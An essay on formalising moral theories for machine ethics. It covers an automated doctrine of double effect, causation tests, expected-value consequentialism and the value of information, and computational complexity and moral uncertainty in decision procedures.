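Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation permits an act with both a good and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions, and each can become a question about the case. In the standard medical example, a doctor gives a terminally ill patient a large dose of morphine, which relieves the pain and hastens death.

| Condition | Question | In the morphine case |
|---|---|---|
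| The act in itself is good or at least indifferent | What kind of act is it? | Is the injection a treatment that doctors may use? |
| The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one | What does the agent intend? | Does the doctor want to relieve the pain or to end the patient's life? |
| The bad effect doesn't produce the good one | Is the harm a means? | Does the drug stop the pain, or does death? |
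| There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect | Are good and harm in proportion? | How bad is the pain, and how much life would the patient lose? |

Peter Cataldo's list of what to assess for the fourth question includes how certain the bad effect is and how much it depends on the act. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require agents to look for less harmful alternatives, so the description has to include the other options.

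This well-known example contains a causal mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, palliative care specialists agree that properly used opioids rarely suppress breathing, and the belief that they hasten death is a myth. If the dose doesn't shorten the patient's life, the doctrine has no bad effect to excuse. The usual discussion also leaves out whether the patient consents. None of the four conditions clearly covers consent, so a missing-facts report based on them alone probably wouldn't mention it.

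### The doctrine as a program

In 2017, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord turned the doctrine into a program, which they describe in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. It was an early system, though two other groups had already tried the same thing with logic programming. The program permits an action if:

1. it finds no proof that the action is forbidden;
2. the action's net utility up to a chosen time is above a threshold $\gamma$;
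3. it can prove that the agent intends at least one good effect, and finds no proof that the agent intends a bad one;
4. the bad effects are not means to the good ones.

Their informal version also requires that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. They left this condition out of the program because checking it requires counterfactual reasoning that is hard to automate.

In the program, $\mathbf{I}(a, t, \varphi)$ means that agent $a$ intends at time $t$ that $\varphi$. In the trolley cases, whoever sets up the case enters an obligation to save the people on the main track, rather than an intention to save them. The agent knows what situation it is in and believes that it has the obligation. A rule of the logic then derives the intention, on the assumption that the agent means to do its duty.

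To test whether a harm $f$ is a means to a later benefit $g$, the program removes the people and things involved in the harm and checks whether the benefit disappears. Let $\Gamma$ be all the background facts, and let $\Gamma_{-f}$ be those that mention nothing involved in $f$. The harm is a means if

$$\Gamma \vdash f \land g \quad \text{and} \quad \Gamma_{-f} \vdash \lnot g,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". For example, a thrown stone is a means to breaking a window, because without the stone the window stays whole.

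Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran the lever and bridge versions of the trolley problem, which they call the switch case and the push case, with two people on the main track instead of five. Philosophers usually call the push case the footbridge case. Each death has a utility of −1, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Either act results in one death instead of two, a gain of 1 over doing nothing.

The switch met all the conditions, and the push failed only the means condition. The diverted trolley would miss the two people even if no one were on the side track, but without the person who is pushed, nothing would stop the trolley and the two would die.

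The test works less well when the harm and the benefit involve the same person, as they often do in medicine. In the morphine case, removing everything involved in the patient's death removes the patient, so nobody gets relief. The test therefore counts the death as a means to the relief, and the program would forbid the injection even if the doctor intended only to relieve pain. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition is imperfect and that objects involved in both the harm and the benefit cause problems.

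### The trolley cases without the intention

Suppose the description gives the kind of act, the number of people and the causal route, but not what the agent intends. That is still enough to settle the footbridge case, because the man's body stops the trolley whatever the agent is thinking, and so the means condition alone forbids the push.

The switch case isn't settled, because the verdict depends on the agent's intention. An agent who wants to save the people on the main track may divert the trolley, but one who wants to kill an old enemy on the side track may not. The procedure should therefore return a missing-facts report that lists the agent's intention. As with a list of bans, an act is forbidden if it fails any condition and permitted only if it meets them all.

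If we know only that someone can save several people through an act that also results in one death, the report should list both the causal route and the intention as missing. It makes sense to ask about the route first, since it is usually easier to check and may make the question about intention unnecessary.

The 2017 program doesn't report that it needs more information. It treats any intention it can't prove as absent. If nobody enters an obligation or an intention, it can't prove that the agent intends anything good, so the switch fails. If somebody enters the intention to save the two people but leaves out the wish to kill an enemy, the program can't prove a bad intention, so the switch passes.

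Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss the need for more information when someone wants to verify another AI system. They ask whether a system's utility function is enough to show that it complies with the doctrine of double effect, and answer, "No, we need more information from the system." In their example, two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, so only the other complies. Before verification can start, someone must be able to establish the system's intentions and prohibitions. The system's designers have to meet this requirement in general, and the program doesn't check for missing information in each new case.

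When a case doesn't state the agent's intention, people tend to assume a good one. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) described a switch case with five people on the main track and varied what they told participants about the aim of Hank, who throws the switch.

| What participants read about Hank's aim | Said he acted to save the five | Judged the act permissible |
|---|---|---|
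| nothing | 59 of 60 | 71.7% |
| to save the five | 53 of 54 | 77.8% |
| to kill the one | 18 of 55 | 49.1% |

Participants who read nothing about Hank's aim answered much like those who read that it was good. The assumption matters, because far fewer people approved when they read that he wanted to kill. (A third of that group still said that he acted to save the five, so the effect of a bad aim may be larger than these figures suggest.)

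### What could show an intention

We can't infer what Hank intended from the outcome, since one death and five rescues are consistent with either aim. McMahan's (2009) *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* discusses two bombers in a just war who bomb the same military facility and destroy the children's hospital next to it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children to die so that the enemy will surrender out of fear, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will be large enough to kill them.

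What an agent values isn't a reliable guide to what it intends either. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out, most people would love to win a million dollars but don't intend to, because they know how unlikely it is.

A plan is better evidence of intention. The terror bomber's orders might list the hospital as the target, or he might have chosen a time when the wards were full. Somebody has to give a planning program an explicit goal, so the intended end is already on record.

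We can also ask what the agent would do if the harm could be separated from the benefit. If the hospital had been empty, the tactical bomber would still have flown the mission, while the terror bomber would have had no reason to. In the switch case, we could ask whether the agent would free the person on the side track if there were time. Levine and colleagues also point out that someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would have left the switch alone, although this wouldn't rule out a grudge against the one person.

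Such evidence may not settle how to describe the intention. *Plans and their Accomplishment* reports Jonathan Bennett's argument that the terror bomber could claim to intend only that the civilians *seem* dead, since that is enough to frighten the enemy. Their actual deaths would then be a regrettable side effect. The difficulty resembles that of choosing how to describe a maxim, but here the wrong description could excuse terror bombing.

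Warren Quinn suggested asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further a purpose by involving them. The terror bomber does, whether he needs the civilians to be dead or only to seem dead. This question is easier to answer from a plan, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades also counts as directly involving a victim, namely himself. Quinn allows such involvement if the benefit is larger than would otherwise be required, so the procedure would again need information about whether the benefit is proportionate to the harm.

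The person answering the question may also have already reached a verdict. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Suppose someone diverts a trolley to save a rare wildflower and kills a workman. Many of us might say that he intended the death, but wouldn't say this if he had diverted the trolley to save five people, although the death has the same causal role in both cases. If a user enters "intended" because the act seems wrong, the procedure returns the user's own opinion.

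### Causes need a theory too

We can answer the questions about means and side effects only if we know what caused what. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, argue that most ethics programs rely on two shortcuts, either of which can distort the verdict.

A program can link the lever to the death by entering the death as a built-in effect of pulling it. Pulling the lever then looks intrinsically bad, like shooting someone, and fails double effect's condition about the kind of act. Alternatively, the program can compare the world before and after the act and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots the person on the side track before the trolley arrives, the program then attributes the death to whoever pulled the lever. Sarmiento and colleagues recommend modelling the lever's effect on the trolley and using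 a theory of causation to connect that effect to any deaths. The 2017 program already models the trolley's movement, but its removal test isn't a full theory of causation.

The obvious theory of causation, that an act causes a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without it, fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, one factory makes speakers and another makes life-saving medicine. Each discharges enough waste into a lake to leave a village without drinking water. If both start production at the same time, the village would still have lost its water if only one had opened, so by this theory neither factory caused the loss.

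Sarmiento and colleagues instead use the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome and wouldn't have been enough without it. When the factories start together, both are causes, but when the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, it is the only cause because the village has lost its water before the second discharge. Sarmiento and colleagues translate their version of the test into answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and prove that the program finds exactly the causes their definition specifies.

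The starting times therefore matter to someone who applies double effect to the medicine factory. If the factories started together, the loss of water is a side effect of making medicine, and has to be in proportion to the lives saved. If the speaker factory started first, the medicine factory didn't cause the loss.

The 2017 removal test has a similar problem. Suppose two bystanders each push a man in front of the trolley, and either man's body alone would have stopped it. If we remove one man, the other still stops the trolley, so neither death counts as a means under the test. By the NESS test, each man's body is a cause of the rescue.

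A better theory of causation shows which facts about a case to request, such as the order of events and whether anyone else was acting at the same time, but it doesn't supply those facts.

### Whether intentions affect permissibility

Several philosophers think that a procedure for deciding what to do shouldn't include questions about intentions at all. McMahan quotes an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson about a pilot who asks in advance whether he may bomb the facility. We tell him it depends on whether he would be aiming at the facility or at the children. Thomson finds it absurd that he should decide by examining his own intentions. In her view, the reasons for and against the bombing are facts about the world, the same for both bombers.

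Thomson also describes Alfred, who buys what he thinks is poison to hasten his wife's death. In fact it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her, despite his intention.

In *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon explains why the doctrine might nevertheless seem right. He distinguishes using a principle prospectively, to guide a decision, from using it retrospectively, to appraise how someone made the decision. The terror bomber's intention shows what was wrong with his reasoning, but the bombing is impermissible because the expected benefit doesn't justify an exception to the ban on killing. For Scanlon, gaining a military advantage can justify such an exception in war, but frightening civilians can't.

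McMahan replies that people who want to act permissibly usually haven't yet formed an intention when they ask what they may do, so they have none to examine. The terror bomber already has an intention, and we can tell him that he may not drop the bombs with that intention. Similarly, Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not in order to kill her. McMahan adds that because Alfred believes the medicine is poison, we also have to specify whether "permissible" is relative to the facts, the evidence or Alfred's beliefs.

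Scanlon objects that people can't choose what they see as a reason, so it makes no sense to demand that they act for a better one. McMahan responds by imagining someone who could save a stranger with almost no sacrifice but doesn't see her need as a reason to help. If Scanlon were right, this person couldn't choose to save her, and letting her die wouldn't be wrong.

McMahan also challenges Scanlon's substitute for intention with a case in which an enemy government surrenders automatically when support for the war falls below a certain level. A bomber kills enough of the war's civilian supporters to end it. He doesn't create terror, and the killing leads directly to a just victory, so Scanlon's account seems to permit the killing, though most people would condemn it.

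These replies answer the argument about the pilot fairly well. The positive case for the doctrine is weaker, because it rests mainly on intuitions about particular cases. McMahan concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, he might not make intention relevant to permissibility. Steinhoff, a critic Moschella discusses, sees no difference in permissibility between acts that differ only in intention. Participants in the study by Levine and colleagues did see a difference, but they may have been judging Hank instead of the act, which is the confusion Scanlon describes.

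If the critics are right, a procedure for deciding what to do need not list the agent's intention among the missing facts it reports. In this table, the kind of act and the proportion of good to harm are known to be acceptable, but the intention is unknown.

| Description | If intention affects permissibility | If only the causal route does |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, causal route given | asks for the intention | permitted |
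| Footbridge, causal route given | forbidden | forbidden |
| Neither causal route nor intention given | asks for both | asks for the causal route |

In the last column, the ban on producing a benefit through harm remains but is purely causal. McMahan doubts that this version of the ban is stable. A "means" is something an agent uses, and without a user, he finds it hard to see why it should matter whether a death causes the benefit or is a side effect of what causes it. Someone who agrees would have to drop this ban too and find another reason to forbid the push.

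Even if intentions do affect permissibility, the relevant intention depends on whose act the procedure is evaluating. McMahan imagines a commander choosing a pilot to destroy a facility, where the mission's importance would justify the foreseen deaths of children. One pilot is incompetent but has a good intention, and the other is skilled but hopes to kill the children. McMahan thinks that the skilled pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may still send him. A missing-facts report would therefore list the pilot's intention when the procedure is evaluating the pilot's act, and the commander's when it is evaluating the decision to send him.

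## Consequentialism and the decision to find out more

A consequentialist judging a bombing needs to know the pilot's intentions only as a clue to what the pilot will do. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes alone, but it has two versions. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) gives the standard statement of the objective version, that a morally right act is one that has the best consequences. On the other version, the right act is the one with the best *expected* consequences, given the agent's beliefs or evidence. Icard and colleagues programmed both versions for Sartre's prisoner. T2, the toy version of act utilitarianism, is objective. The two versions lead to very different reports about which facts are missing.

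### Jackson's three drugs

Jackson (1991) gives a well-known example in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Jill, a physician, has to treat John's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a value of 90 to the relief, 100 to the cure and −100 to John's death, and makes B and C equally likely to be the cure.

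| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

If actual outcomes decide what is right, the verdicts on B and C aren't settled, and the missing-facts report lists only which of the two is the cure. But A is forbidden in every completion, because whichever drug turns out to be the cure would have been better than A.

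Yet A is surely the drug Jill should prescribe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would blame her for prescribing B or C even if she got lucky. So a settled verdict can be terrible advice. A procedure that ruled out every act with a settled verdict of "forbidden" would leave Jill with two drugs, one of which kills John. Choosing the act most likely to be right wouldn't help her either, because B and C each have an even chance of being right and A has none.

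If expected value decides, A wins by 90 to 0, and Jill needs no more information to reach a verdict. She would like to know which drug is the cure, but the calculation uses a probability of one half instead.

### A list that nobody can complete

Jill's list has one entry because nothing else is at stake in the example. In ordinary cases, a theory that judges by actual outcomes requires information about every effect of every option, however distant.

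In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. So a different child is born, and everything that child goes on to do is an effect of helping the old lady.

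It is tempting to assume that such effects fade, like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on the act probably grows with each generation. It is also tempting to assume that the good and bad effects cancel out. They do to some extent, but rarely completely. If each of $n$ independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the average distance of the total from zero is about

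$$\sqrt{2n/\pi}.$$

That is about 80 units for 10,000 effects and about 800 for a million. The benefit to the old lady is tiny by comparison. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act has better actual consequences than another.

Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, turned this ignorance into an influential objection, that consequentialism makes what we ought to do depend on effects about which we have no clue. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, replies that the objection should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. We can't rule out that we are dreaming, but that doesn't show that there is no such world. Similarly, an act may be right because of its effects even if nobody can know them.

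That is a reasonable defence of consequentialism as a criterion of rightness, but the doctor still needs a procedure. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that we can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we can recommend strategies based on them. Mason questions the criterion itself, and finds it very odd to define rightness by consequences centuries ahead, even though our acts cause them.

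Greaves answers with expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant when walking past wouldn't, but the reverse is just as likely. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, they contribute zero to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past, so we can ignore them.

This requires a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects it because such principles can give contradictory probabilities. If we know only that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, while dividing them into ten colours gives it 1/10. The objection seems weaker for the old lady, where the two hypotheses are mirror images and there is no obvious other way to divide the possibilities.

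The symmetry also reduces the number of missing facts the agent needs. Fred Feldman argued that expected values are even harder to find than actual ones, because we would have to estimate each option's total. Greaves answers that we need only the difference between the options. An expected-value procedure can therefore ignore every effect whose probability is the same whatever the agent does.

Many cases aren't symmetrical, however. If the doctor admits a mistake, the widow may sue. A lawsuit could make the hospital safer or take money away from patients. There is some evidence for each effect and no obvious way to weigh it. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and accepts that indifference doesn't solve it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which makes cluelessness a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

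### What an expected-value procedure still has to know

Calculating expected value requires the options, their possible outcomes, and the value and probability of each outcome. With all of these, the calculation always gives a verdict, but any of them can be missing from a description of a case.

To judge whether Jill acted rightly in prescribing drug B, someone else has to know what she believed or what evidence she had. Suppose she misread the literature and was sure that B was the cure, although the evidence did not support this. She ought to have prescribed B relative to her beliefs, but A relative to her evidence. The facts an outside judge is missing are now about Jill instead of the drugs. Jill herself always has some beliefs to work with, so the expected-value version seems never to need more information when agents apply it to their own choices.

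The list may also omit a possible outcome. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, present a program that compares actions by evaluating each in hindsight from its possible outcomes, which somebody must supply. If nobody has thought of an allergic reaction to drug A, the program assigns it no probability and has no basis for delaying a decision.

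People have the same limitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of neolithic people trying to anticipate their effects on twenty-first-century society. They couldn't have asked the right questions. A missing-facts report can list only facts that someone has the concepts to describe, so neither version of consequentialism could report such a gap.

### Asking as one more option

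Even if a verdict always follows, an expected-value consequentialist can have a reason to ask for more information, because "find out first" can be one of the options being compared.

Suppose the husband died in pain. The doctor can tell the widow the truth, which is worth 0, or the comforting falsehood, which is worth 10 if she never learns the truth and −20 if she does. If the probability of discovery is $p$, the falsehood has an expected value of

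$$10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p.$$

At $p = 0.3$ this is 1, so the falsehood narrowly beats the truth.

Suppose the doctor can first find out for certain whether the widow would discover the truth. In the 70% of cases where she wouldn't, the doctor tells the falsehood, and the outcome has a value of 10. In the rest, the doctor tells the truth, and the outcome has a value of 0. The expected value of choosing after finding out is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 more than the expected value of choosing now. The doctor should therefore find out first if doing so reduces the value by less than 6.

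The general formula covers answers that are less than certain. Let $u(a,s)$ be the value of act $a$ if the facts are $s$, and let $e$ be a possible answer to the question. The value of information is

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid e)\,u(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

The first part is the expected result of hearing the answer and then choosing the best act, and the second is the expected result of choosing the best act now.

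| Chance of discovery | Value of the falsehood | Best choice now | Value with perfect information | Most that asking could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.4 | falsehood | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | falsehood | 7 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 0 | either | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | −8 | truth | 4 | 4 |
| 0.95 | −18.5 | truth | 0.5 | 0.5 |

T2 would list discovery as a missing fact in all five rows, because whether it happens could change which act has the best actual outcome in each. Under expected value, finding out whether it will happen matters far more in some rows than in others, and when the chance of discovery is 2%, it is hardly worth making a telephone call to find out.

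Asking is most valuable when the two acts tie in expected value. The tie here exists only because the doctor doesn't know whether the widow will find out, and learning the answer would break the tie. In Formal Raising, by contrast, the tie is between two *fully described* options.

Answers to real questions seldom give perfect information. Suppose the doctor can ask a nurse whether the widow has requested the post-mortem report. Of the widows who would discover the truth, 80% request it, and of those who wouldn't, 10% do. If the initial chance of discovery is $p = 0.3$, a "yes" raises it to about 77%, and the doctor should tell the truth. A "no" lowers it to about 9%, and the doctor should tell the falsehood. The expected value of asking first is 5.1, which is 4.1 more than that of deciding without asking.

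At $p = 0.02$ the same question has no value, because the doctor would tell the falsehood whatever the nurse said. Even a "yes" raises the chance of discovery only to about 14%, and the falsehood remains the better choice as long as this chance is below one third.

The same reasoning shows when Jill should order a test before choosing a drug. A perfect test is worth 10, the difference between the cure and the relief. If the test identifies the cure with probability $q$, following it has an expected value of

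$$100q - 100(1-q) = 200q - 100,$$

which is more than 90 only if $q$ is above 0.95. A test that is right 94% of the time sounds useful, but Jill would still prescribe A after seeing the result.

This version of consequentialism therefore doesn't need a separate output for "more information needed". If speaking to the nurse lowers the score by 1, asking first scores 4.1, telling the falsehood scores 1 and telling the truth scores 0. The verdict is that the doctor ought to ask the nurse, and that saying anything to the widow before asking is wrong.

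### Good's theorem and its conditions

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information never has a negative expected value for someone who maximises expected utility.

Let $a$ be the best act before the agent hears the answer. The agent can still choose $a$ afterwards, so after each answer the best act is at least as good as $a$. The average value of $a$ over all the answers is its value now. Asking and then choosing the best act is therefore at least as good, on average, as choosing $a$ now. It is strictly better if some possible answer would make another act better than $a$.

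The argument relies on these conditions:

- asking costs nothing, and neither does the delay;
- asking doesn't change the options, the value of the outcomes or the probabilities of the facts;
- the agent will revise the probabilities correctly and then choose the best act;
- the agent now expects to do so.

The first condition fails for Bales's drowning man, who can't wait. The second fails if the doctor asks the widow whether she plans to read the report. Suppose the question makes her suspicious and raises the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.95. Even if her answer were perfectly reliable, the doctor could expect only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without asking, so the doctor should not ask even though the question is free.

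The last two conditions fail for a doctor who knows that reading the chart would make them panic and choose worse. Such a doctor may do better by asking a colleague to read it.

### When the probabilities are vague

The doctor may not have a precise probability of discovery. Perhaps we can say only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A common way to represent this is a set of probability functions, one for each admissible estimate. The expected value of the falsehood then ranges from 4, if the probability is 0.2, to −5, if it is 0.5, while the expected value of the truth is still 0.

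The idea of a settled verdict applies here too, with probability functions in place of completions. If the chance of discovery were between 0.01 and 0.2, the falsehood would score between 9.7 and 4 and would beat the truth on every estimate. If the chance were between 0.2 and 0.5, some estimates would favour the falsehood and others the truth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of view about such cases:

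| View | Result for the doctor |
|---|---|
| If it is indeterminate which act has the higher expected value, it is indeterminate what the agent ought to do | no verdict |
| An act is permissible if at least one admissible estimate favours it | both acts permitted |
| A further rule decides, such as choosing the act with the best worst-case expected value | tell the truth |

Greaves tentatively accepts the first view, which gives a procedure a good reason to say "no verdict yet" and ask for evidence that would narrow the range. The second always gives a verdict, but Andreas Mogensen worries that it permits nearly everything once we consider long-term effects. A choice that might affect an outcome worth a million units gains or loses 10 units of expected value if its probability changes by 0.00001, and nobody can estimate such probabilities to five decimal places. The third gives definite advice,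 though the doctor now tells the truth because of an attitude to vague evidence. (Not everyone traces cluelessness to vague probabilities. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches a formal account that doesn't rely on them.)

Vague probabilities can also make free information harmful. Suppose the hospital tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send the widow a report that would reveal the truth. The chance of discovery is exactly 1/2, so the falsehood scores −5 and the doctor should tell the truth. A colleague has seen how the coin landed and knows whether the widow's cousin is a nurse. The doctor has no idea whether the cousin is a nurse. The colleague offers to say only whether the two facts match, meaning that either the report goes out and the cousin is a nurse, or the report doesn't go out and the cousin isn't a nurse.

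If the colleague says they match, the probability that the report goes out becomes the probability that the cousin is a nurse, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the colleague says they don't match, it becomes one minus that probability, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. Either way, the expected value of the falsehood now ranges from −20 to 10. The doctor had a clear verdict before hearing the answer and, on the first view, has none afterwards. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes precise probabilities.

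A procedure can also work without numbers. Welch (2017), in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*, proposes judging only which state of the world is more plausible and which outcome is better. With two acts, these judgements can combine in nine ways. Six favour one act over the other, one is a tie, and two give "no decision" because plausibility favours one act and utility favours the other.

Welch uses Kant's murderer at the door to illustrate the problem. A lie saves the friend only if the murderer believes what he hears, and the truth saves the friend only if he doesn't. Suppose we think he is more likely to believe us, but that a rescue without a lie would be the better outcome. Plausibility then favours lying and utility favours honesty, so the method gives no decision. It does show what information is missing, namely how much more likely he is to believe us and how much better a rescue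 without a lie would be.

### Can rules require someone to find out?

A consequentialist has a reason to seek more information whenever the information is worth more than the effort of getting it. Holly Smith argued that deontologists' own principles give them no such reason.

The plain ban on lying gives the doctor no reason to find out more. If the doctor hasn't read the chart and supposes that the husband died peacefully, the ban permits saying so. Reading the chart could only turn that statement into a lie, but a conscientious doctor would read it anyway.

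Other rules do give a reason to find out more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who can't remember the details of an old promise and doesn't know whether a certain act would break it. If the duty is to keep promises, and not merely to avoid *knowingly* breaking them, that person has a reason to look up what they promised.

A code can also contain a separate duty to inquire, such as "read the chart before you speak to the family". This rule is easy to follow, but it requires the same effort whether the family wants to know about the pain or about the time of death. A more flexible rule, such as "take reasonable care to check", needs a standard for how much care is reasonable. That standard will presumably depend on how likely a mistake is, how bad it would be and how hard it is to check, which are the factors that determine the value of information.

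The formula can also be applied to the bans themselves, as Lee-Stronach does in reply to Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to represent an absolute ban with ordinary utilities, by capping the value of saving lives at 100, however many are saved, and counting the killing of an innocent person as −1000. No number of rescues can then justify a killing that is certain to violate the ban.

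Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have an example that suits this. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop it is to shoot him. The theory permits killing someone who is trying to murder the ten, but forbids killing someone who doesn't know what he is doing. Suppose that saving ten lives is worth 90 and that the chance of the skier's innocence is 5%. Shooting then has an expected value of

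$$90 - 0.05 \times 1000 = 40,$$

and not shooting has a value of 0. If we could first find out by radio whether he knows about the avalanche, we would shoot only if he did, and could expect 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. The question is worth up to 45.5.

A utilitarian who simply counts deaths does not need the radio, because one death is better than ten whether or not the skier is innocent. In this case the follower of rules has to find out more before answering, which is the reverse of the common contrast between the two.

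The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to choose the numbers. Many deontologists would deny that killing an innocent person can be assigned any number, and a ban on such killing gives no basis for choosing between −1000 and −5000. With −5000, shooting someone who has a 5% chance of being innocent would be wrong.

### All the facts and still no verdict

More facts are no help when the difficulty is working out what follows from them. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. The best salad isn't simply a mixture of the best ingredients, since sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and taste terrible together. A customer who wants the best possible salad has to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are

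$$2^{30} - 1 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}823$$

of them. Someone who could judge one per second would need about 34 years.

A hospital with 30 possible projects has the same problem if the benefit of each depends on which others it funds. The manager may be able to say immediately how good any given package is, but there are too many packages to assess them all, and a report of missing facts would be empty.

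The amount of computation needed to judge a plan depends on the moral theory. Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel studied the complexity of judging action plans when the planner has every fact, under principles like the three that Krarup and colleagues used for their robot. For act-deontology, the time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan. For utilitarianism, which requires checking that no better state is reachable, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

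Rules can give quicker answers, but only if someone has already labelled each action as good, bad or neutral. Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows too fast for any computer to handle. Deontology's difficulties come from general rules, logic and the meaning of moral terms, among other things. A rule such as "do not deceive" does not specify which words are deceptive in which situations, and Kant's test also requires working out how everybody else would respond.

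An agent with limited time has to leave something out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, distinguish breadth, which is how many people and relationships the agent considers separately, from depth, which is how far ahead the agent follows the consequences. In their simplified model, breadth $b$ and depth $H$ cost

$$\alpha b + \beta b H^{\,k},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and $k$ is at least 1. If $k = 1$ and following the consequences accounts for most of the cost, considering twice as many people means looking about half as far ahead.

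The example is an online moderator who wants to reduce polarisation among five users: two extremists, two moderates, and one person who connects the groups. The moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. A score nearer to zero is better.

| How far ahead the moderator looks | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
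| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| without limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who stops after two steps sanctions the connector and misses the later backlash. Less breadth can lead to the same mistake. If the moderator groups the connector with the extremists, all three must receive the same treatment, which rules out the better option.

In this example, the moderator knows exactly how the users influence each other. No fact is missing, so a report of missing facts could not reveal the mistake. A procedure that stops early should report how far it searched, much as a program with defaults should list its assumptions.

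Kanwal and colleagues then treat moral theories as different ways of saving effort. In a scheme they call a caricature, utilitarians spend their effort on breadth, contractualists spend it on depth, and deontologists save it by ruling out options in advance. The scheme helps explain why rules are convenient, but it measures every strategy by how closely it approximates one ideal, total welfare over time. A Kantian who refuses to lie isn't trying to approximate that total, so having more computing power wouldn't lead them to reconsider.

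### Should a theory count for less when its facts are hard to get?

If one moral theory needs facts that we can't obtain and another doesn't, we could rely more on the second. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, develop this idea for agents that are uncertain which theory is right. Such an agent gives each theory a weight, called a credence, and chooses the act with the highest weighted average score. Szabo and Modgil adjust the weights separately for each act, according to how well each theory can evaluate that act in the circumstances.

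In their example, a firefighting robot called FROBO is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains insulin that dozens of diabetics may need if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO has time for only one room. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but that calculation depends on a hasty forecast about the blockade. Its only deontological rule is to go where someone is in immediate danger.

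At first utilitarianism has a weight of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. Because the forecast is unreliable, Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian weight for the left room by 0.1 and leave the other at 0.4. This gives 0.06 and 0.4, which they rescale so that they add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.06}{0.46} \approx 0.13, \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.46} \approx 0.87.$$

For the right room the weights stay the same, since FROBO can easily predict that it would save the patient.

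In the paper's numerical example, utilitarianism gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology gives them 0 and 3. The right room wins, but it would also have won without the adjustment to the weights, by 1.2 to 0.6. The adjustment would change the result if deontology gave the right room 1 instead of 3. The left room would then win by 0.6 to 0.4 under the original weights, and the right room would win by 0.4 to 0.13 under the adjusted ones.

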